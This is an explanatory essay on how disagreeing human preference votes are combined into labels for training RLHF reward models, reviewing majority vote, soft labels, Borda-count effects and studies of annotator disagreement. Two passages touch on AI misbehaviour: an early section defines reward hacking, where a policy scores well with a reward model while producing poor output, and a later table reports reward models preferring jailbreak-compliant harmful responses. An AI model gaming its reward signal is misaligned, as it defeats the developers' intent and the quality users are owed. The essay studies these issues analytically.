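# Evaluating alternatives to consensus labels in human preference data for reward models

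## How human votes become a reward model

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores how good the response is. AI developers train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to train another language model, or to pick the best of that model's outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) still describes it as the dominant way to fit language models to human preferences.

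People who judge the same pair of responses often disagree. Before training, developers usually reduce the votes to a single consensus label, most often by majority vote. Researchers have proposed many other ways to collect and use the votes, but finding out whether any of them produces a better reward model requires a careful experiment.

Human judgement matters most where no program can check the answer. Developers can automatically reward correct arithmetic or working code, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of story-writing, where creativity, pace and plot are hard to check this way. Judging a response is also far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF.

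### From two responses to a trained policy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and clear version of the procedure, in which OpenAI researchers used three steps to train a model to summarise Reddit posts.

1. They drew pairs of summaries of the same post from several sources, mostly language models, and asked paid labellers which summary was better.
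2. They took a language model that could already summarise, added a final layer that outputs one number, and trained it to give the higher number to the summary the labeller had picked. This was the reward model.
3. They trained the policy, which is the language model that writes the summaries, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely.

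A reward model learns from a limited range of text, so if training in the third step pushes the score too far, the policy's summaries score well but read badly, a failure known as reward hacking. To limit this, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. They also tried best-of-N, a simpler method that draws N summaries, scores them all and keeps the top one, without training the policy further.

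Coyne's outline of the pipeline has an extra step between collecting the judgements and training the reward model, which is to combine the answers if several annotators judged the same pair. This step also arises in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the judgements without a separate reward model.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Most reward models trained on comparisons rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

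P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. A margin of zero gives a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the margin, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it, and a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

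To train the model, developers need a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. The usual choice is cross-entropy. Write p for the probability above, and let y be 1 if the label favours A and 0 if it favours B:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

With a single label, one of the two terms in the loss is zero. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response, −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is the form most papers use.

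A prompt in one of the datasets below asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53. If a half-trained reward model scored the long response 1.2 and the short one 0.4, the margin would be 0.8, and the model would predict that a person will prefer the long response with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69. The loss would be −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the label favoured the long response and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if it favoured the short one. The correction to the scores would be a little more than twice as strong in the second case.

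Now suppose that five people voted and the long response won three to two. The majority label is "long", the same as after a vote of five to zero. Training on that label lowers the loss by widening the margin, and the loss keeps falling however wide the margin gets. At a margin of 3, the loss is 0.05 and the model is 95% sure of the long response, even though two of the five people preferred the short one. In practice, a reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once, and similar pairs with the opposite majority narrow the margin. But the closeness of this vote is lost before training begins, because the label records only which response won.

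### Four ways to reach one label

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the main study of disagreement in human preference data, describes majority vote as the standard way to combine annotators' votes. Majority vote needs a rule for ties, which are common when the number of annotators is even.

A second method is adjudication. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which presents a benchmark for reward models that score the work of AI agents, used this method in a human check of its labels. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third, senior annotator settled their disagreements. When the choice is between two responses, this gives the same result as a majority vote of the three.

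When annotators give graded answers, developers can average them. NVIDIA has published the most detailed procedure. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to rate each pair of responses from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. They kept the three votes closest to one another, took the mean and rounded it to a whole number. They dropped a pair if those three votes still spanned more than two points or if the rounded mean was zero.

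The recipe and a majority vote can produce different results from the same votes. The first two rows below are invented, and the last two are Wang and colleagues' examples.

| Votes | Majority vote | Averaging recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | Response 2 | Mean 2.3, rounds to 2: Response 2 is better |
| −2, 1, 1, 2 | Response 2 | Discards −2; mean 1.3, rounds to 1: Response 2 is slightly better |
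| −1, −1, 1 | Response 1 | Mean −0.3, rounds to 0: pair dropped |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | Tie | Discards −3; the rest span 4 points: pair dropped |

In the second row, one annotator clearly preferred Response 1, but the final label doesn't reflect this. The two filters removed 10% of the pairs because their scores were too spread out and 22% because their mean score was near zero, or about three in ten pairs in total.

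Dropping contested pairs, on which annotators split, is also common outside NVIDIA. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark that covers images, audio and video as well as text, removed 15% of its samples because the annotators reached no consensus. *HPSv3* (2025) collected 9 to 19 votes on most pairs and trained its reward model for generated images only on pairs with above 95% "confidence" between annotators. If confidence means the majority's share of the vote, only unanimous pairs survived, since 18 votes out of 19 is 94.7%.

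### Why developers want one label

Lambert reports that almost everyone converts graded votes into a winner and a loser before training. This is partly for simplicity, since the loss above takes votes in that form.

Another motive is protection against careless or confused annotators, and the 2020 summarisation work gives a sense of how much protection a vote buys. Two labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, where coin-tossing would give 50%. On pairs that enough people had judged, Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer among three labellers and compared it with a researcher's choice. Agreement with the researchers rose from 72% for one labeller to 77% for the vote of three. (The 77% is sometimes easy to misread as agreement among labellers.)

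That gain is close to what random error alone would produce. If everyone, including the researchers, made independent errors at the same rate on every pair, 72% agreement would mean that each person is right about 83% of the time, and a majority vote of three people would match a researcher about 78% of the time. These assumptions suit a project in which OpenAI trained its labellers to reproduce the researchers' own standard, but they suit other tasks less well. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the project, OpenAI warned that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard where people disagree about what a model should do.

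Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison of summaries, because three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs. They also found that filtering the training data generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence helped less than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with others did not help.

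NVIDIA's experience, by contrast, seems to support filtering out disagreement. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) discarded about half of the annotations they collected for *HelpSteer2*. A reward model trained on the roughly 10,000 pairs that remained scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test, against 73.9% for the same base model trained on HH-RLHF, an older and much larger dataset from Anthropic. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses, annotators and form of judgement, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the filtering. I would put more weight on the 2020 result because it came from varying the filter within one project, though it is old and concerns a single task.

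The last motive is to get a clean test set. Measuring accuracy requires a right answer for every pair, and a pair without a clear winner adds noise to every model's score. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, collected three judgements per pair and excluded preference pairs on which all three differed or the majority called a tie. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues kept only high-confidence labels in the validation set they used to choose between reward models. Test sets built this way contain hardly any contested pairs, so they can't show how a reward model behaves on such pairs.

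### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Few public datasets show how much disagreement the consensus label hides, because most developers collect one vote per pair or publish only the combined label. Two exceptions are MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, and HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA. HelpSteer2 first appeared with only combined scores, and Zhang and colleagues later released the individual scores.

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale that allows ties. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of preference strength, reports that about 26% of the votes are ties. The official binary labels come from a majority vote.

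In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response separately, on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other attributes. Three people initially rated every pair. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, NVIDIA's vendor recruited two more. Zhang and colleagues derived a preference from the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. They also restored the contested pairs that NVIDIA had removed, so their version of the dataset is larger than the published one.

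| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2, with contested pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,461 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotators in total | 189 or 227, by different counts | About 1,000 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference, so the 39% and 24% exclude mild splits. The two figures are not quite comparable because a fourth vote gives a pair one more chance to split. The order of the datasets reverses for strong disagreement, where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

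Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If p(o) is the observed rate of agreement and p(e) the rate to expect from people who answer at random but use each answer as often as the real annotators do, then

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges graded whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, and they agreed 84.3% of the time. Because the judges gave most answers the same grade, chance alone would yield 74.7% agreement, so kappa is (0.843 − 0.747) / (1 − 0.747) = 0.38.

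The weighted version, which Zhang and colleagues use, also accounts for how far apart two ratings are. It squares the distance, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The score is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. MultiPref's score of 0.268 means that the annotators' squared disagreement was about 73% of what random matching of their answers would give. For HelpSteer2, the figure is about 61%. Expertise did not eliminate the disagreement in MultiPref, where the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time (Jha, 2026, *Whose Gold?*).

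Published agreement figures are often much higher, and a reader should check whether the developers computed them before or after filtering. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the later collection of direct comparisons, weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three closest votes and dropped the widely spread pairs, and to 0.878 without the pairs that averaged zero. Discarding votes that disagree necessarily raises agreement among the rest. For the successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, the developers filtered in the same way and report 0.890 on the remaining 40,476 pairs, including those that averaged zero. They explain that a large spread suggests either an overly subjective task or annotators who missed something important. The filter removes both kinds of pair, although Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to differences of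 taste and unclear prompts.

Alternatives to the consensus label fall into three families, which differ in the data they need. The first trains on disaggregated judgements, either one by one or as a soft label, which is the fraction of annotators who preferred a response. These methods need several votes on at least some pairs. The second predicts the choices of particular annotators or groups, so the dataset must record who cast each vote. The third uses structured judgements, in which annotators choose a response and also give the strength of their preference, their confidence, ratings by attribute or written reasons. Developers usually have to plan for these judgements before collection starts.

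## Deciding what the reward model should predict

Testing these alternatives requires a right answer to compare them against, and a contested pair has more than one candidate. In the necklace example, where annotators voted three to two for the long response, a majority-trained model with a margin of 3 gave that response a 95% probability of being preferred. A model trained on the soft label would give it about 60%. If the test label is the majority choice, the majority-trained model does better, with a loss of 0.05 compared with 0.51 for the soft-label model. The soft-label model does better if the test counts all five votes, because its loss is then 0.67 and the majority-trained model's is 1.25.

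Both tests are sound, but they measure different things. The target is the quantity a developer wants the reward model to predict. A test built on one target favors the method trained on that target. Most tests use a single label per pair, so they usually favor training on the consensus label.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) found something similar with real data in *What Majority Labels Hide*. They trained classifiers to detect sexism in Arabic YouTube comments, each labelled by three native speakers. They trained one version on the majority label, one on the vote share and one on each annotator's label separately. The versions were almost level when scored against majority labels, with average macro-F1, which weights both classes equally, between 0.751 and 0.755. The majority-trained version did worst at predicting vote shares, with an average distance from the actual shares of 0.508, against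 0.486 for the version trained on vote shares and 0.470 for the one trained on separate annotators. This is weak evidence, since only 5 of 16 individual comparisons showed a clear difference, and one of the five favoured majority labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga also cite a starker case from EXIST, a 2023 competition on detecting sexism in English and Spanish tweets, where the team that came top on majority labels ranked only 14th to 16th on vote shares.

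Those are classifiers, but the choice of measure matters for reward models too. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on the same MultiPref votes, once as majority labels and once as soft labels. With a one-billion-parameter base model, the majority arm was more accurate on RewardBench, by 58.6% to 44.7%. It was nevertheless worse on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the label (0.310 against 0.264, where lower is better). With an eight-billion-parameter model, the soft-label arm won on both measures. So the head start is not decisive, perhaps because soft labels carry more information about each pair. (An accuracy of 44.7% is worse than coin-tossing, so the small model's results say little about soft labels in general.)

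### Five possible targets

| Target | The model should predict | Suitable tasks | A dissenting vote is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | Which response most people prefer | One default for a broad public; questions that people agree to settle by vote | A vote for the losing side |
| Share of people | What fraction prefers each response | Offensiveness, humour and other matters of community opinion | Part of the answer |
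| Choice of a person or group | What this user or community would choose | Personal assistants; products for one profession or region | Information about somebody else |
| Compliance with a written rule | Which response follows the guideline better | Safety policies, content moderation, house style | A misreading, or a gap in the rule |
| Fact of the matter | Which response is in fact correct | Medication doses, working code | A mistake, or a minority that is right |

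The share of people who prefer each response contains more information than the majority choice, because the majority can be worked out from the shares but the shares can't be recovered from the majority. Predicting the choice of a particular person or group requires a personalised reward model, or at least one that takes the group as an input.

Coyne suggests choosing the prediction target based on the annotators' role. Annotators may judge as the developers would, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or have authority of their own, like a small legislature drawn at random from the public. Coyne treats tone of voice as mainly the developers' decision, offensiveness as a question for evidence about the community, and medication doses as a question for evidence about facts. Coyne leaves whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy to annotators with authority.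 Majority rule is a natural starting point in that case, but Coyne thinks it needs a further argument about fairness, particularly if the same minority might lose every time.

Many preference datasets use one overall question that covers several of these targets. Coyne notes that even helpfulness breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The long response about necklaces might be more accurate but still bore most readers. Coyne proposes collecting and processing each kind of judgement separately. Someone comparing methods on an existing dataset can take the smaller step of sorting the test pairs by task and stating a target for each group.

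### Annotators' own views or one guideline

The instructions to annotators largely determine which targets a dataset can serve. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of instructions. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply the view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. Descriptive data suit the majority, share and group targets, while prescriptive data suit a written rule.

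Röttger and colleagues showed how much the instructions matter by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
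| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators. The last row is the most useful for anyone reading a dataset's documentation. Asking annotators to apply criteria made a difference only when the criteria were detailed, and those given a short definition seem to have relied on their own opinions. The experiment used a yes-or-no question about hate speech, and comparisons of two long responses may be harder to standardize with guidelines. High agreement also shows only that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, and the guidelines could be poor.

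Disagreement has a different meaning under each approach. In prescriptive data, it means an annotator needs retraining or the guidelines need repair, so kappa is a reasonable measure of quality. In descriptive data, a low kappa may reflect varied opinions or careless annotation, and the votes alone can't separate the two because no right answer is specified. Descriptive data also need many annotators per item. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens, if not hundreds, but most preference datasets have one vote per pair, and even MultiPref has only four.

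Many developers have not clearly chosen either approach. Coyne quotes OpenAI as saying that InstructGPT, an early use of RLHF on a general assistant, was "aligning to our preferences", meaning the researchers' preferences. OpenAI preferred labellers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Yet its instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that labellers could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A preference label therefore estimates the researchers' opinion in OpenAI's dataset and the crowdworkers' opinion in Anthropic's.

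If the target is a written rule, annotators can also record which part of it they applied, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. Most datasets don't include this information, which lets a reviewer tell whether two annotators interpreted the same part differently or applied different parts.

### How all the votes can overrule the majority

For a single pair of responses, the majority choice and the vote share always favour the same one. With three or more responses, they can favour different ones. Suppose 100 raters rank three responses to one prompt from best to worst, and 51 choose the order A, B, C while 49 choose B, C, A.

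| Comparison | Votes | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51 to 49 | A |
| A against C | 51 to 49 | A |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | B |

A reward model trained on the three majority labels puts A first, because A wins both its comparisons. Now train a Bradley-Terry model on all 300 votes, with each pair equally common. The relevant quantity is the total share of votes that each response wins over its two comparisons:

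- B: 0.49 + 1.00 = 1.49
- A: 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02
- C: 0.49 + 0.00 = 0.49

This model ranks B first. With C's score fixed at 0, the scores that minimise the loss are about 0.80 for A and 1.51 for B.

This happens because, when the loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted chances of winning add up to the same total as its actual win shares. For B, the model predicts a 67% chance of beating A and an 82% chance of beating C, for a total of 1.49. A response with a larger total must have a higher score, because raising a response's score raises its predicted chance of beating each of the others. The scores therefore rank the responses by total win share.

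Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, in general, ordinary preference learning with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count. They define the Borda count as the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that awards points by rank. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to the favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Here B gets 149 points, A gets 102 and C gets 49, which are the win shares multiplied by 100.

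The proof assumes unlimited data, equally common pairs and a model that can give any score to any response. No real reward model meets all three conditions, and many datasets have only two responses per prompt. But a reward model generalises across prompts, so A, B and C can be whole styles of response rather than single responses to one prompt.

B could be a reasonable winner, since every rater puts it first or second, whereas 49 put A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says the Borda count generally favours options that most people can accept over those with sharper majority support. A developer who wants a default that few people dislike may well prefer B. But if the raters were settling a question by majority vote, choosing B would overrule them. The Borda count can also overrule majorities larger than 51 to 49. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal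 Lottery* (2025), two people rank colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, although three of the five people prefer blue to red.

The ranking also depends on which other responses the developer includes. Without C, response A would beat B by 51 to 49. B overtakes A once raters compare each of them with C about 4% as often as they compare A with B. Raters can also exploit the rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 51 supporters of A falsely ranked B last, A would win with a win share of 1.02, against 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

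Training on every vote doesn't guarantee accurate vote shares. The model in the example predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do. A model that gives each response a single score can't do better on all three pairs at once, because the differences between scores have to add up. If A scores about the same as both B and C, then B and C must score about the same as each other, yet everyone prefers B to C. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a more clear-cut case, in which two-thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. The best single-score model rates all three equally and predicts 50% for each pair. Training on majority labels doesn't solve the problem, because those labels form the same cycle.

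Dong and colleagues also cite a result that RLHF does respect majorities if only one person labels each comparison. This offers limited reassurance, because a single vote on a pair is automatically the majority, whatever a larger group would have chosen.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a related problem in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, but a standard reward model isn't given the criterion used for each pair. The researchers tested reward models on pairs in which one response complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to extract harmful content, and the other was safe.

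| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

This experiment shows that putting two targets into one dataset without recording which is which produces a model that compromises between them in a way nobody specified. It can't confirm that the compromise follows the Borda count exactly.

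A comparison of methods can penalize a model for minimizing the loss it was trained on. Against majority labels, the model that ranks B first would get two out of three pairs right, and its only error would be on a pair that the raters split 51 to 49.

### Arguments for consensus and for disagreement

The case for consensus is strongest where a developer needs the same behaviour every time. Whether a reward model penalises a dangerous answer should not depend on which five annotators happened to see it. A written rule also lets outsiders read the standard and object to it. These are good reasons for prescriptive annotation, but weaker ones for majority voting. If trained annotators split over a safety rule, somebody has misread it or the rule has a gap, and taking the majority label hides the problem. Röttger and colleagues add that the choice of rule can disregard minorities who had no part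 in writing it.

On factual tasks, soft labels can preserve annotators' errors. If two of five annotators approve a wrong medication dose, a soft label trains the reward model to score their mistake as a legitimate preference. Voting can remove such errors. When each annotator is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute is concerned with such cases, where the model knows more than its judges and the judges share biases or blind spots. Its example is code that people can't assess just by reading it. Running the code or asking an expert would give a better test label than a larger vote.

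A developer may also want one product with one character. Coyne accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in how their models speak, and adds that developers who impose their own standard remain clearly responsible for the results. The objection is that this leaves a few people in charge of questions that affect everyone. That seems harmless for style, but for political controversies Coyne favours a representative group whose decisions the developer agrees to accept.

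Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, make the fullest case for preserving disagreement. They separate errors, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from real differences in judgement, which they say developers should not try to eliminate. In their view, a preference dataset should represent the variety of human values as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), even if doing so makes no model more accurate. They recommend using the methods of a careful survey to recruit annotators, releasing every individual vote, and collecting ratings and descriptions as well as choices.

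One reply is that a model often has to choose a single action. Xu and colleagues concede this and compare the model to a court, which issues one binding ruling but publishes dissenting opinions. They also accept that their proposals cost more.

A more serious difficulty is that keeping every vote does not by itself help the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves out the grants, majority labels rank that answer first, and so does a Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote. Helping the other 20% would require knowing who they are or how much the information matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that even then, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences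 could be dangerous.

Keeping individual votes is still useful in practice whatever the target, because a developer can compute a majority label from them later but can't recover the votes from the label. Their value in training is less certain. It depends on how much of the disagreement is error, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that telling error from real variation remains difficult in practice.

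## Finding out why annotators disagree

A small pilot can show how much of the disagreement is error before a method is chosen. In the necklace pair discussed earlier, three of five annotators preferred the long response. The other two votes could have at least five causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Why two people chose the short response | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | They skimmed the long one or clicked the wrong button | Screen annotators, or take a majority of more votes |
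| Unclear task | The prompt doesn't say who the gift is for, and each response suits a different recipient | Rewrite the prompt or the instructions |
| Unstable opinion | They had no real view and might choose the long one tomorrow | Allow ties, and treat the vote as weak evidence |
| Stable taste or value | They nearly always prefer short answers | Train on vote shares, or predict each person's choice |
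| Different reading of "helpful" | They took it to mean quick to use, while the others took it to mean thorough | Define the word, or ask about each quality separately |

Using the wrong method to handle disagreement can make the problem worse. A model that learns each annotator's choices will fit noise if the annotators had no settled opinion, and a majority vote will erase lasting differences in taste.

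### Reading the contested pairs

The easiest first step is to read the pairs on which annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They drew up a list of ten causes, grouped into four classes, from 100 randomly chosen contested pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they applied the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement.

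| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
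| Errors | Hallucinations and other mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one cause. One underspecified prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described itself as a reliable database, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. With samples of 50 or 100 pairs, a figure such as 38% has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points, so only the large differences in the table mean much.

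Zhang and colleagues found that more than 75% of disagreements involved factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes, so they trained reward models on every vote.

The finding is better supported than the conclusion. They coded only contested pairs, but most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length or layout, including pairs on which everyone agrees. Coding some of the pairs with full agreement would have shown whether a difference in length makes a split more likely. The list also has no category for annotator carelessness, since the "errors" are mistakes in the responses. Nobody can tell from reading the responses whether an annotator misclicked, or whether someone who preferred the short response would choose it again.

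### Asking the same people in a different format

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested whether disagreement depends on the pair of responses, the annotators or the form of the question. Thirty-three computer science students annotated 720 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, with two students assigned to each pair. The students rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. At another time, they chose the better response in each pair and recorded whether it was a little or much better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

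Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices, but the students disagreed about different pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a case ambiguous if two students were at least three points apart. The ambiguous cases in the two formats overlapped by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.11 to 0.15 for unrelated sets of that size. The preference implied by a student's two ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, with "no preference" counted as a separate answer.

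Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the pair. Their design can't establish this, because no student answered in the same format twice. The results would look much the same if the students had changed their minds between sessions. With only two votes per pair, chance also strongly affects which pairs look ambiguous. As for the choice of annotators, the experiment compared the students with language models of up to eight billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about differences among people.

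A pilot should use the format planned for the main collection, because annotators may disagree about a pair when they rate its responses one at a time but agree when they compare them.

### Are the opinions stable?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgements used in RLHF are not genuine preferences. They start from survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer: non-attitudes, which come from people with no opinion; constructed preferences, which people make up on the spot from whatever stands out; and measurement artefacts, which come from misreading the task.

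They looked for all four in two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recorded conversations between language models and people born in 75 countries, who scored the responses from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Neither dataset is typical preference data, and PluriHarms contains no model responses.

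Ghafouri and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required (maximum 1) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |
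| Average gap between the ratings | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures don't fit together. If four-fifths of the pairs were less than 15 points apart, the other 136 would need an average gap of at least 59 points for the overall average to be 23.7. Yet the 44 of them that Ghafouri and colleagues examined most closely averaged 35. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% across 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, which is more in line with the median annotator.

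More importantly, neither rate measures how often people changed their minds. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 involved identical responses. The others compare ratings of different responses to similar prompts, and PRISM asked people to score up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt because some would be better than others. The PluriHarms rate is based on seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of them. Someone who rated the more harmful prompt 20 points higher would count as inconsistent.

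In 44 PRISM cases, the same person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

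These cases show that such reversals happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many identical repeats people scored alike. Someone who scored the same greeting three times would also produce three pairs, so a single person may account for 3 of the 44. Some pairs may have been scored on the same screen rather than at different times, because after the first turn PRISM showed two responses from the same model together, and both could easily be the same short greeting.

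The classification depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided nobody could have one about greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

**The effect of wording.** The three PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent make a better test. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred 5.0% of the time for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24.2% of the time for two requests to manipulate a nuclear reactor. But a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and the first reactor request, which mentions ignoring alarms, could reasonably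 seem worse than the second, which asks for maximum power output. No prompt was repeated unchanged for comparison, so some of the large gaps may be ordinary instability in people's ratings.

The most practically important result comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who report that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. They also report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. If these findings are right, counting every vote equally makes a safety dataset more permissive.

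However, they measured inconsistency without repeats, by sorting the prompts into themes and comparing the variation in each person's ratings within a theme with the variation in a random selection of that person's ratings. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who gives 5 to an innocent question about reactors and 95 to a request for sabotage will look less consistent than one who gives 80 to every prompt about reactors. The 13-point gap may therefore reflect a difference between people who read the details and people who react to the topic.

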